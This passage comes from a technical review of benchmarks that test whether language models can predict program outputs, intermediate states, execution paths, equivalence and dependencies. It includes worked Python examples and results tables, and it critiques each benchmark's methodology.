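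This is good evidence against the simple view that a model which predicts outputs better will repair software better, but weaker evidence that prediction is useless for repair. These models solved fewer than a quarter of the repair problems, and may have failed for reasons that better prediction couldn't fix, such as not finding the right file. They also skipped reinforcement learning, the stage in which the full Code World Model practised repairing software, so they had little chance to learn to apply prediction to repair. Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark tests final outputs and intermediate states, conclude more modestly from the same result that researchers should measure prediction separately from agent performance.

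Earlier attempts to improve code writing by training models to predict output had mixed results. Austin and colleagues' largest model solved 3.6% more of the MBPP writing tasks after training on output prediction than after training on writing. With 80 attempts per task, Nye and colleagues' original model solved 62% of these tasks, but the version trained on execution traces solved 54%.

The skill seems to carry over better to tasks that involve careful step-by-step work. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for tracking a program's variables correctly as well as for the final output. The trained models gained an average of 5.33 points on mathematics tests without training in mathematics, and 3.11 points on code reasoning in 17 programming languages. But the training began with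 worked solutions from a larger model, so some of the gain in mathematics may come from imitating that model's reasoning.

### Why not just run the code?

A programmer or a coding agent can find out what a function returns by running it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an interpreter solves output prediction outright and would greatly help with input prediction, but they argue that a good code model should still be able to follow code as a strong programmer can. This is a sound reason to test models without an interpreter, but it assumes that the skill is useful instead of showing that it is.

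Debugging and code review provide better arguments for the skill's usefulness. Running a program shows what happens on one input, which someone has to choose. A reviewer who suspects that a function fails on some lists must think of a list that would expose the fault, which is a form of input prediction. Developers also need to know what output to expect in order to recognize a wrong one. If `sum_list` returns 24 for [2, 3, 4], a developer notices the bug because the sum should be 9, and then has to work out which line caused the error.

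Running code can also be slow, or impossible when part of the program is missing. *World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* aims to reduce the work of testing many candidate repairs. It uses the Code World Model to simulate the tests and rank the candidates without running them. Such a ranking could save time even if some predictions are wrong, provided that the chosen repair is checked with real tests.

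These uses require a broader understanding of code than CRUXEval measures. A reviewer seldom needs to know the exact string a function returns, but often needs to know whether it can fail on an empty list or whether a change affects the code that calls it. CRUXEval's functions are also short and self-contained. Even MBPP functions with nested loops execute about seven times as many lines as CRUXEval's, according to *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025). A bug may also depend on an intermediate value that is gone by the end of the run.

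## Predicting what happens during a run

A correct output does not show that a model followed the run that produced it. HumanEval contains a function for finding the largest prime factor of a number, printed here without its helper `is_prime`:

```python
def largest_prime_factor(n):
    largest = 1
    for j in range(2, n + 1):
        if n % j == 0 and is_prime(j):
            largest = max(largest, j)
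    return largest
```

For the input 15, the function returns 5. A model can work this out from the function's name alone, because 15 is 3 × 5. A model can also misread the loop and still answer correctly. For example, it would answer 5 if it wrongly predicted that the loop stopped at 10. Questions about the run can expose such mistakes.

### REval's four questions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, introduced REval, which has 3,152 problems based on HumanEval and on ClassEval, a collection of hand-written Python classes. In each problem, a model answers four questions about one line of a program. For the line that updates `largest`, with 15 as the input, they are:

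- Does the run reach this line? (Yes.)
- What are the value and type of a variable after it? (`largest` is a whole number, 3 the first time and 5 the second.)
- Which line runs next? (The `for` line.)
- What does the program return? (5.)

GPT-3.5-Turbo and Code Llama 34B answered that `return largest` runs next. That line comes next in the text, but the loop still has numbers to check, so execution goes back to the `for` line, as GPT-4-Turbo correctly answered.

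| Correct answers (%) | GPT-4-Turbo | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the line reached? | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Value and type of a variable | 71.4 | 35.6 |
| Next line | 57.7 | 19.4 |
| Output | 82.6 | 61.8 |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. On average, the models were much better at predicting outputs than values or next lines, although the output depends on both. One reason may be that the programs keep their names and descriptions, which can reveal the output but not which line runs next.

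REval also has a consistency score, based on the assumption that each question requires the knowledge needed for the one before. A consistent model should therefore never fail a question and then pass a later one. A model gets 1 for a problem if all four answers are right, 1/2 if only the output is wrong, 1/4 if only the first two are right, and 1/8 if only the first is right. Any other pattern scores 0. The final score is the average over problems, multiplied by 100. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5, and the models averaged 10.3.

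The assumption behind this score does not always hold. In the example, the `for` line runs next whatever value `largest` has, so a model that got the value wrong and the next line right would score 0 even though its two answers are consistent.

The score adds information that the plain accuracies lack. If each model's four answers had been independent, GPT-4-Turbo would have scored about 35 instead of 42.5, and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 15 instead of 20.6, so each model's correct answers tended to cluster on the same problems. This could be because the models tracked some runs accurately and others poorly, or because some problems were easier on all four questions.

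REval's results depend on the prompt too. Most of the models tested answered without writing out any steps. When the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote them out, its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 21.4% at predicting the next line but fell from 62.6% to 55.8% at predicting outputs. *CodeMind* (2024) compared output prediction on programs and models it shared with REval. Every model did better with CodeMind's prompt, which includes more guidance and a worked example.

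### CoRE: outputs multiplied by intermediate states

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined questions about outputs and intermediate states in a single score. They collected 255 working programs, all written by language models, for 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. They had models write 243 questions about intermediate states and took the reference answers from recorded runs, and five experts checked the results. They call these questions probes, a term also used for the unrelated classifiers that researchers train on a model's hidden states.

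Gao and colleagues gave the question-writing models an example probe about a loop over the list [1, 5, 9]. The first pass changes nothing. Each later pass doubles the current number, adds the number before it and keeps only the last digit of the result. The question is what the second pass stores in place of the 5. The answer is 1, the last digit of 5 × 2 + 1 = 11.

The score for a problem is

$$\text{score} = I \times W$$

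where I is 1 if the model predicts the right output for every program and every test input, and 0 otherwise, and W is the share of probes it answers correctly. A model with perfect outputs and three of four probes right scores 0.75. A single wrong output reduces its score to 0, however many probes it gets right.

| Model | Outputs, direct (%) | Outputs, with steps (%) | Probes, direct (%) | Probes, with steps (%) |
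|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.62 | 87.91 | 18.96 | 64.93 |
| o3 | 83.52 | 82.42 | 9.73 | 67.60 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.93 | 68.13 | 62.40 | 64.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.04 | 64.84 | 67.95 | 64.76 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.09 | 56.04 | 61.90 | 63.00 |

The output columns give the share of problems for which the model got every output right. In the "direct" columns, the model was prompted to give only an answer, and in the others it was prompted to work through the program step by step.

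Gao and colleagues emphasise GPT-5's results with direct prompting, where it got nearly all the outputs right but fewer than a fifth of the probes. They call this "superficial execution", meaning that the model reaches the right output but invents the states in between. A simpler explanation is that the direct prompt left GPT-5 no room to work out the states. Its probe score rose from 18.96% to 64.93% when it was prompted for steps. This supports the simpler explanation, since a model that could not track intermediate states would be unlikely to improve so much from a change of prompt.

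But lack of room to write out steps can't be the whole explanation, because the outputs depend on the same states and GPT-5 predicted the outputs well under the direct prompt. It may have recognised familiar algorithms or produced hidden reasoning before answering, which the prompt did not prevent. Claude 3.7 shows the opposite pattern, scoring 12.09% on outputs and 61.90% on probes. Writing out steps made little difference to the probe scores of Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

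The form of the answers may also have lowered some probe scores. Under the direct prompt, o3 did about as badly on probes as Qwen-3, which scored 9.38% and is a much weaker model on this benchmark. Gao and colleagues print their prompts for outputs but not for probes, so readers can't check whether the marking program rejected correct states because of their form. With written steps, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on probes, even though their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. Such different models are unlikely to have scored so similarly by chance. Some probes may be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, which would limit every model's score.

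The published figures contain a further puzzle. The output scores are all multiples of 1/91, which doesn't fit a benchmark of 60 problems.

CoRE's results show that output scores are a poor guide to accuracy on intermediate states, but they don't establish how GPT-5 reached its outputs. The benchmark tests outputs and states with separate questions, so a model that gets a state wrong when asked for it didn't necessarily use a wrong state when it predicted the output.

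### Why written steps help

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A loop in which each step depends on the previous one may need more sequential steps than the model has layers, and a model that must answer immediately can't run such a loop step by step. If the model writes out the steps, it gets another pass through the layers for each token and can use what it has already written.

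Theorists have made this argument precise for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) considers finite-state machines, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and track which of a fixed set of states they are in. A transformer can simulate such a machine if it writes intermediate tokens in proportion to the input's length. Without these tokens, it can't do so for inputs of every length unless two classes of problems that researchers generally believe to be different are the same. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more broadly that, with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can.

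*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested the idea on small transformers trained to combine a long sequence of operations, such as shuffles, into a single result. Models that wrote out their steps were correct at every input length, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps. Models that answered without steps failed once the input was too long for their depth.

These results don't show how long a loop a particular commercial model can trace without writing out the steps. They also apply only to steps that must be done in sequence, and a model can avoid many of those by recognising an algorithm or finding a formula.

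Models that write out their steps can still make mistakes in them. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models on 427 programs, and the models predicted the result of a run with 85% to 98% accuracy. The failures included wrong arithmetic, skipped statements, misunderstood built-in functions and final answers that didn't match the model's own working. Giving the models tools corrected 58% of the computation errors. The study examined only steps that led to a wrong result, so it doesn't measure how often faulty steps lead to a right one. In the earlier scratchpad experiment by Nye and colleagues, faulty steps rarely led to a right result.

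### Checkpoints in longer runs

The 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, a different group from REval's, tests much longer runs than CRUXEval, and the models work without tools or code execution. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to difficult programming contests. Each case has four tasks:

- Predict the final output for an input that leads to a short run.
- Predict the final output of the same program for an input that leads to a longer run.
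- State the values of chosen variables at a checkpoint inside a loop of the longer run.
- State the values of the same variables immediately after the loop.

One case uses a contest solution that reads a string of zeros and ones. Here is its central loop, slightly rewritten:

```python
total = zeros = ones = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
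    total += ones
print(total)
```

The program prints 9 for the short input, "00110". The long input repeats "01" 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. At the checkpoint after 501 steps, `total` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500. After the loop, `ones` is 2 and `total` is 251,502, which the program prints.

A model doesn't have to work through all 1,002 steps. On the long input, `ones` takes the values 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6, 2 and so on. It is always 2 after a "1", and it grows by 2 from each "0" to the next. The total is therefore

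$$(0 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 1000) + 501 \times 2 = 250{,}500 + 1{,}002 = 251{,}502$$

Finding this pattern requires a good understanding of the loop, arguably a better one than tracing it step by step does. But a model that finds it may not need many steps of reasoning to predict the result of a long run.

| Correct answers (%) | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
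|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

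Reasoning mode made the largest difference. Without high reasoning, overall accuracy fell by about 50 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 33 for Qwen3.8-27B. This is stronger evidence than CoRE's that written steps help, because the effect appears in all three models and on all four tasks. The comparison doesn't measure how much reasoning a model needs, since each provider sets its own "high" level and how much computation it allows.

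Every model with high reasoning did worse on the long runs than on the short ones, and worse still on the states. The number of steps may explain the drop, but Chen and colleagues warn that they did not isolate its effect. A longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer.

Their more detailed analyses leave the question open. In 2,397 comparisons between a shorter and a longer run of the same Python program, models got only the shorter run right 528 times and only the longer run right 147 times. But in a later analysis that accounted for task type, model and program source, neither the length of the run nor the amount of data in memory clearly predicted errors. Programs with more branches and loops weren't consistently harder either.

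The lower scores on states also have several possible causes. A state answer must give several values in a fixed format, and one error makes the whole answer wrong. If a model independently got each of three values right 86% of the time, it would get all three right 64% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on states may therefore reflect the number of values required as much as any special difficulty in predicting the middle of a run.

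In a small side experiment, Chen and colleagues chose 12 difficult programs and gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct statement of a rule that the program's loop follows, such as how one value depends on the previous ones. The model got 26 of 36 answers right with the rule and 24 without it. When it also had to explain its reasoning, it got 24 right either way. In some answers, it stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit from providing the rule, but it suggests that the model sometimes knows what the loop does and still makes mistakes in working through it.

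The models did worst on a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The routine finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, and 30 cases use it with different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 answers right, none of them about states. The other six settings got none right. Answers had to match exactly, but ignoring stray spaces at the ends would have added only five correct answers. Because the 30 cases share one routine, they are weak evidence about library code in general, and scores this close to zero can't show what made the routine so hard.

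### Changing the path of a run

In all these tests, a model predicts what happens on a given input. A tester often needs to do the reverse and find an input that makes an untried part of a program run. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) pairs the two tasks in DexBench. Given a program and an input, a model first lists the lines that run. In a separate prompt, it changes the input so that the program takes a branch it had missed.

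The benchmark has 445 such pairs, based on programs from CRUXEval, HumanEval and PythonSaga, a set of harder Python exercises. The predicted list of lines has to match the recorded run exactly. The researchers test the changed input by running the program and checking whether it enters the branch, so many answers can be right.

This function, with its variable renamed, is one of the CRUXEval programs:

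```python
def f(text, value):
    letters = list(text)
    if letters.count(value) % 2 == 0:
        while value in letters:
            letters.remove(value)
    else:
        letters.clear()
    return "".join(letters)
```

In the original input, `text` is "abbkebaniuuwrzvr" and `value` is "m". The text contains no "m", and zero is even, so the run reaches the `while` line but never enters the loop. It would enter the loop only if `value` were a letter that occurs an even number of times, and at least twice. Claude Sonnet 4 worked this out but then chose "b", miscounting its three occurrences as four. The letters "a", "u" and "r" would all have worked.

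In another failure, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong about how Python splits text into lines. Reaching the branch required a text with an empty line, and the model suggested "A" followed by a line break. Python's `splitlines` method doesn't produce an empty line at the end of such a text, so the run never entered the branch.

| Correct on the first attempt (%) | CRUXEval: lines | New input | Both | PythonSaga: lines | New input | Both |
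|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.9 | 94.3 | 87.6 | 59.6 | 91.5 | 55.3 |
| Grok-4 | 85.6 | 93.0 | 79.9 | 55.3 | 93.6 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 36.2 | 83.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 72.1 | 51.0 | 6.4 | 57.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 |

On the harder programs, models found new inputs far more often than they listed the right lines. An input may need to meet only one condition to enter a branch, whereas a list of lines must cover the whole run.

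Hasanov and colleagues argue that success on both tasks is better evidence of understanding than success on either alone. If both tasks relied on the same understanding of a program, a model should tend to pass or fail them together. Yet the combined scores are close to what they would be if success on one task were unrelated to success on the other. For GPT-5 Mini on PythonSaga, multiplying the scores on the two tasks, 36.2% and 83.0%, gives 30.0%, and the actual combined score is 29.8%. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the CRUXEval programs, the same calculation gives 86.7%, and the actual score is 87.6%.

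Hasanov and colleagues sorted the mistakes that four leading models made when listing the lines a program executes, and their counts add up to 483. In 217 cases the model included a line that Python doesn't execute, such as a blank line or a comment. Another 132 were empty or incomplete replies, and 72 came from misreading the instructions. Only four came from misjudging which way a condition or loop would go. The scores therefore reflect how carefully these models apply the rules for listing lines more than how well they follow a run.

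The study also tried removing the original input from the second task, so models had to write an input from scratch. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the HumanEval programs rose from 77% to 93%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that changing an existing input requires deeper reasoning about causes. But both versions use the same scoring rule, and a model could ignore the original input and still get full credit. The extra material may instead have confused GPT-5 Mini. It often gave its new input in the wrong format or returned nothing, so some of the lost points had little to do with reasoning about the program.

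On the CRUXEval programs, the reasoning model QwQ-32B passed both tasks in 11.4% of cases, compared with 18.1% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. This seems to conflict with the benefits of reasoning mode, but DexBench prompts every model to write out its reasoning before answering, so the figures compare two kinds of training rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

### Runs through real projects

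Most of these programs fit on a page. For *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026), Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues wrote 480 questions about tests in 12 real Python projects, the largest with about 760,000 lines of code. A typical question is about a run that passes through 28 different functions and executes nearly 4,000 lines, counting repeats. Models could open any file in the project but could not run the code.

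GPT-5.4 did best, answering 37.71% of the questions correctly. On questions about a single test, it was right 69.57% of the time about the path through one function, 48.11% about the values of variables, and 25.64% about a path across several functions.

The model scored only 6.78% on data flow, which requires finding the assignment that supplied the value each time the program reads a variable during a run. The answers can be long, and one missing or extra item makes an answer wrong. In a question about the mathematics library SymPy, the reference answer has 44 pairs of assignments and uses, but the model listed 260 because it included functions other than the one it was asked about. This is partly a failure to keep to the question, but under exact matching it lowers the score as much as a failure to follow the code.

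Strict marking doesn't explain most of the errors. Taherkhani and colleagues inspected all 299 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and judged that 93% differed substantially from what had happened in the run. Another 5% were near misses, and 2% were correct answers in the wrong form. In some of the other failures, the model identified the right loop but gave a variable's value from an earlier pass through it.

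## Judging equivalence, dependence and call structure

A recorded run shows what a program does on one input, but several benchmarks test models on questions about many possible runs or the relations between a program's parts. For example, a programmer who replaces a slow function with a faster one needs to know whether the two give the same result on every input, and someone who edits a line needs to know which other lines the edit could affect.

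### Why no procedure can decide equivalence

Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. No procedure can decide this correctly for all pairs of programs, and the proof is short. Take any program `P` and any input `x`, and write two functions:

```python
def a():
    P(x)
    return 1

def b():
    return 1
```

If `P` finishes on `x`, both functions return 1 and are equivalent. If `P` runs forever, `a` never returns, so they are not equivalent. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every pair could therefore decide whether a given program finishes on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows more generally that no procedure can decide, for all programs, a property of what they compute that some programs have and others lack. Behaving the same as `b` is one such property.

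A tool can still prove that some pairs of programs are equivalent, as long as it is allowed to leave others undecided. Benchmark builders have an easier task because they can choose the pairs. They can derive one program from another by a change whose effect they know, which makes the labels much more reliable than those in BigCloneBench, which are based on a looser idea of similarity.

### EquiBench

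Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EquiBench*, built 2,400 pairs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. This equivalent pair, adapted from one of their prompts, looks different:

```python
def sort_a(nums):
    for i in range(len(nums) - 1):
        for j in range(len(nums) - 1 - i):
            if nums[j] > nums[j + 1]:
                nums[j], nums[j + 1] = nums[j + 1], nums[j]
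    return nums

def sort_b(nums):
    return sorted(nums)
```

The first function swaps neighbouring numbers until the list is in order, and the second uses Python's built-in sorting. Both return the same list. An inequivalent pair can look almost identical:

```python
# Version 1
for num in nums:
    if num not in unique:
        unique.append(num)

# Version 2
for num in nums:
    if num in unique:
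        unique.append(num)
```

If `unique` starts empty, version 1 collects each number once. Version 2 never adds anything, because an empty list contains no numbers. Li and colleagues correctly label this pair inequivalent, but their explanation, that version 2 collects only the duplicates, is wrong.

| Category | Language | Source of the equivalent pairs | Average of 17 models (%) | Best model (%) |
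|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCE | C | A tool removes code that has no effect | 47.9 | 68.8 |
| CUDA | CUDA, for graphics processors | A compiler arranges one calculation in two ways | 52.4 | 62.3 |
| x86-64 | Assembly | A search program finds a new instruction sequence and proves it equivalent | 65.8 | 84.5 |
| OJ_A | Python | Two accepted solutions to a contest problem | 67.3 | 84.2 |
| OJ_V | Python | A program and a copy with renamed variables | 76.4 | 91.5 |
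| OJ_VA | Python | Different accepted solutions, with renamed variables | 67.0 | 83.2 |

Li and colleagues made the inequivalent pairs by removing code that has an effect (DCE), pairing different calculations (CUDA), keeping instruction sequences that failed a test (x86-64), or pairing an accepted contest solution with a rejected one (OJ_A). The definition of equivalence also varies. Equivalent DCE programs must have the same variable values at corresponding points of a run, while equivalent CUDA programs need only produce the same result, ignoring rounding.

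*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out that tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so the contest labels are weaker than the proofs for assembly code.

Guessing would give 50% in every category. The best model overall, o3-mini, reached 78.0%. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before.

### Signs that models judge by similarity

GPT-4o classified every equivalent CUDA pair as inequivalent, along with 99.0% of the inequivalent pairs. It therefore scored 49.5% by answering "inequivalent" almost every time. Even o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of the equivalent CUDA pairs and 69.5% of the equivalent assembly pairs. Li and colleagues attribute these missed equivalences to rewriting that makes equivalent programs look very different.

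That explanation is plausible, but the models may also answer "no" when code is long and hard to follow. CUDA programs in the benchmark average 437 lines. Length is a less likely cause in the assembly category, where programs average 14 lines. Models can also score high on the inequivalent CUDA pairs without understanding the code, because programs for different calculations look different.

Li and colleagues also tested for the opposite mistake, calling programs equivalent when they are not. After o3-mini had correctly judged two CUDA programs equivalent, they deleted a line that makes parallel threads wait for one another, so some threads could read data before others had finished writing it. The model still called the programs equivalent, and did so again when they deleted a different line of this kind instead. It corrected both answers after a hint about the missing lines. A model that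 relies on similarity would be expected to make this mistake, but the experiment covered only one pair of programs.

Similarity can't explain the DCE scores. A model that always answered "equivalent" because the programs looked alike would have scored 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.5%, which is too far below 50% to be chance over 400 pairs, so something else about the pairs must have led to its wrong answers.

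Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, reran two categories with o4-mini, which scored 82% on OJ_A and 91% on OJ_V. They also measured how similarity affected its judgments of about 3,000 other pairs of contest solutions. A higher CodeBLEU score made o4-mini more likely to answer "equivalent", even after they accounted for the correct answer, the problem's difficulty and the code's length and language, but the correct answer influenced its judgments far more. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it judged equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, and the share of inequivalent pairs it judged equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%.

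Sun and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 81 pairs on which o4-mini had repeatedly failed. All three models got the same 24 pairs wrong. Some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels, since the labels are also based on contest tests.

There appear to be no public results for the leading models of late 2026 on all six EquiBench categories. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) used the benchmark to test a model trained on equivalence in Haskell. The training brought little or no gain on the C, CUDA and assembly categories, which suggests that skill at judging equivalence doesn't transfer easily between such different kinds of code.

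### Newer models and longer programs

In *CodeWalk*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Java. They started with pairs of methods labelled by human reviewers and kept the pairs whose labels were confirmed by two sets of tests. To make harder items, they chained the first method of every pair into one long program and the second into another, so that each method's output became the next one's input.

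GPT-5.6 Sol judged 98.8% of single pairs correctly and 72.3% of ten-pair chains. Kimi K3 fell from 95.3% to 73.3%. Both models still identified nearly all the inequivalent chains, but only about half of the equivalent ones. A model that accepted each equivalent pair 97% of the time, independently, would accept 0.97^10, or 74%, of the equivalent ten-pair chains, so errors on single pairs don't fully explain the drop. Current models, like the older ones in EquiBench, seem to answer "not equivalent" too often as the comparison gets harder.

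A model can also reach the right verdict on equivalence for the wrong reason, so a high score can hide a much weaker grasp of what each change to the code does. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) pairs short Python programs with versions containing one to five small edits, at most one of which changes the program's behaviour. Mistral-Small-24B judged equivalence correctly for 94.71% of the pairs, but identified the edit responsible in only 54.44% of the inequivalent ones. Qwen3-235B scored 99.69% and 93.47% on the two tasks when it wrote out its steps, and 85.73% and 37.29% when it did not.

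### CORE: dependence and information flow

Other benchmarks cover relations within a single program. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, tested models on three relations from static analysis, the study of code without running it. Their benchmark is unrelated to Gao and colleagues' CoRE of 2026, which combines questions about outputs and intermediate states. This five-line program, with its lines numbered, contains all three relations:

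```python
1  price = int(input())
2  total = price + 5
3  free_delivery = False
4  if total > 100:
5      free_delivery = True
```

- Data dependence holds when one variable's value goes into computing another's. The value of `total` on line 2 depends on `price`.
- Control dependence holds when a condition determines whether a line runs. Line 5 depends on the condition on line 4, but line 4 always runs.
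- Information flow combines the two. Line 5 stores the fixed value True, so its value isn't computed from `price`. But anyone who sees that delivery is free can tell that the price is above 95, so information has flowed from `price` through `total` to `free_delivery`.

Security researchers use information flow to check whether a program could reveal a secret such as a password.

Xie and colleagues wrote 12,553 questions about 180 functions in C or C++, Java and Python, each 21 to 100 lines long. An analysis tool drafted the labels, two of the researchers checked them, and a third settled disagreements. One task is to determine whether a relation holds between two places in the code and, if so, to give a path of direct links between them. A separate task is to list everything that affects a given variable or line. The table gives results for 1,584 of the questions.

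| Model | Relation exists (F1, %) | Correct path (%) | Complete list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.56 | 72.80 | 42.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.74 | 84.02 | 50.25 |
| Claude 3.7 | 82.07 | 57.13 | 25.82 |
| GPT-4o | 74.16 | 43.56 | 14.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.93 | 28.48 | 3.28 |

The first column makes the weaker models look better than they are. The relation exists in 47% of these questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 64%.

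The scores for complete lists are low partly because the lists are long. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed every source correctly in 75.66% of cases for control dependence (4.0 items on average), 49.43% for data dependence (7.7 items) and 26.73% for information flow (17.0 items). A model that got each item right 92.5% of the time would complete lists of those lengths in 73%, 55% and 27% of cases. Information flow may therefore be no harder per item than the other relations.

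In a loop, a line near the end can set a value that an earlier line reads on the next pass. When the source of a dependence came after its target in the text, the models' F1 fell by up to 49.5%. The models seem to treat text order as a cue to the direction of influence.

Most of the models also identified control dependence better than data dependence. *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in older code models and suggests that this is partly because control dependence often has clear markers in the code. The word `if` marks a control dependence, but finding a data dependence requires following values from line to line. No CORE results for the leading models of 2026 appear to be public.

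### TraceEval: which functions call which

CORE's labels required a lot of checking by hand. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceEval, a benchmark whose labels come from recorded program runs. It tests whether models can recover a program's call graph, the list of which functions call which. Developers use call graphs to find code that a change might affect.

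The programs come from more than 1,600 public repositories. Files from such projects seldom run alone, so GPT-5.4 replaced their missing parts with simple stand-ins and added a driver, a short piece of code that starts the program with chosen inputs. A tracing tool then recorded the calls. Li and colleagues kept 10,583 programs that ran without errors and made the same calls in three repeated runs: 3,820 in Python, 3,226 in JavaScript and 3,537 in Java. They say GPT-5.4 left the original functions intact, but their printed prompt includes instructions to simplify if needed and keep the code to 15–40 lines, so some programs may be simpler than the originals.

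| Model (2,129 test programs) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8 | 81.9 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 78.4 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.5 | 23.1 | 31.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 found most of the recorded calls, but about a third of the calls it listed were not in the record. Some of these were calls on branches that the run never took, as in this JavaScript example, simplified and with its variables renamed:

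```javascript
function parse_simple(value, path) {
  if (is_string(value) && is_array(path)) {
    return concat(path, value);
  }
  return inherit(path);
}
parse_simple("abc", ["x", "yy"]);
```

The driver on the last line passes a string and an array, so the function returns before it reaches `inherit`. Claude Opus 4.6 listed that call anyway. This is a real error, because the task is to list the calls that occur when the program runs, and the model is given the driver's inputs.

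But a developer who plans to change `inherit` needs to know that `parse_simple` can call it, even if one run doesn't. Recorded calls are proven to be possible, but the record omits any possible calls that the driver's inputs didn't trigger. TraceEval therefore tests whether a model can follow a particular run more than whether it knows all the calls a program could make. A model that listed every possible call would score lower on precision, even though many developers would prefer its answer.

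Other errors were about naming. In Java, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes listed a class name when the program created an object, although the tracing tool records object creation differently or not at all. Li and colleagues don't report how common each kind of error was, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from misreading the code.

Their training experiment suggests that scores depend heavily on the benchmark's conventions. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder improved from 9.5% to 65.1% after training on 8,454 other programs from the collection, surpassing GPT-5.4's 60.0%. Such a small model is unlikely to understand code better than GPT-5.4, so it had probably learned what the expected answers look like. The comparison also favoured the trained model because it wrote out brief reasoning before answering, while the prompt for the untrained models ruled out explanations.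 No TraceEval scores for newer models appear to be public.

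## Rewriting programs, inputs and language rules

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on surface cues is to change one thing about an item and check whether the model's answer changes only when it should. Renaming a program's variables doesn't change its output, so the model's answer should stay the same. A new input, or a new rule for what `+` means, usually changes the correct answer. If the model scores lower on the changed items than on the originals, this suggests that the change caused the drop. But some changes make an item harder even for a model that ignores surface cues.

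### One function in two versions

This function scores a guessing game, with two points for a hit and one point off for a miss:

```python
def score(guesses, target):
    points = 0
    for g in guesses:
        if g == target:
            points = points + 2
        else:
            points = points - 1
    return points
```

For the guesses [3, 5, 3] and the target 3, it returns 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. The next version does the same thing:

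```python
def f(v0, v1):
    v2 = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(v0):
        if v0[i] != v1:
            v2 = v2 - 1
        else:
            v2 = v2 + 2
        if i < 0:
            v2 = v2 * 10
        i = i + 1
    return v2
```

It combines four common rewrites. Neutral names replace the meaningful ones, and a `while` loop with a counter replaces the `for` loop. The two blocks of the `if` statement have changed places, and `!=` replaces `==` to compensate. The multiplication by 10 is dead code, which never runs because `i` is never negative.

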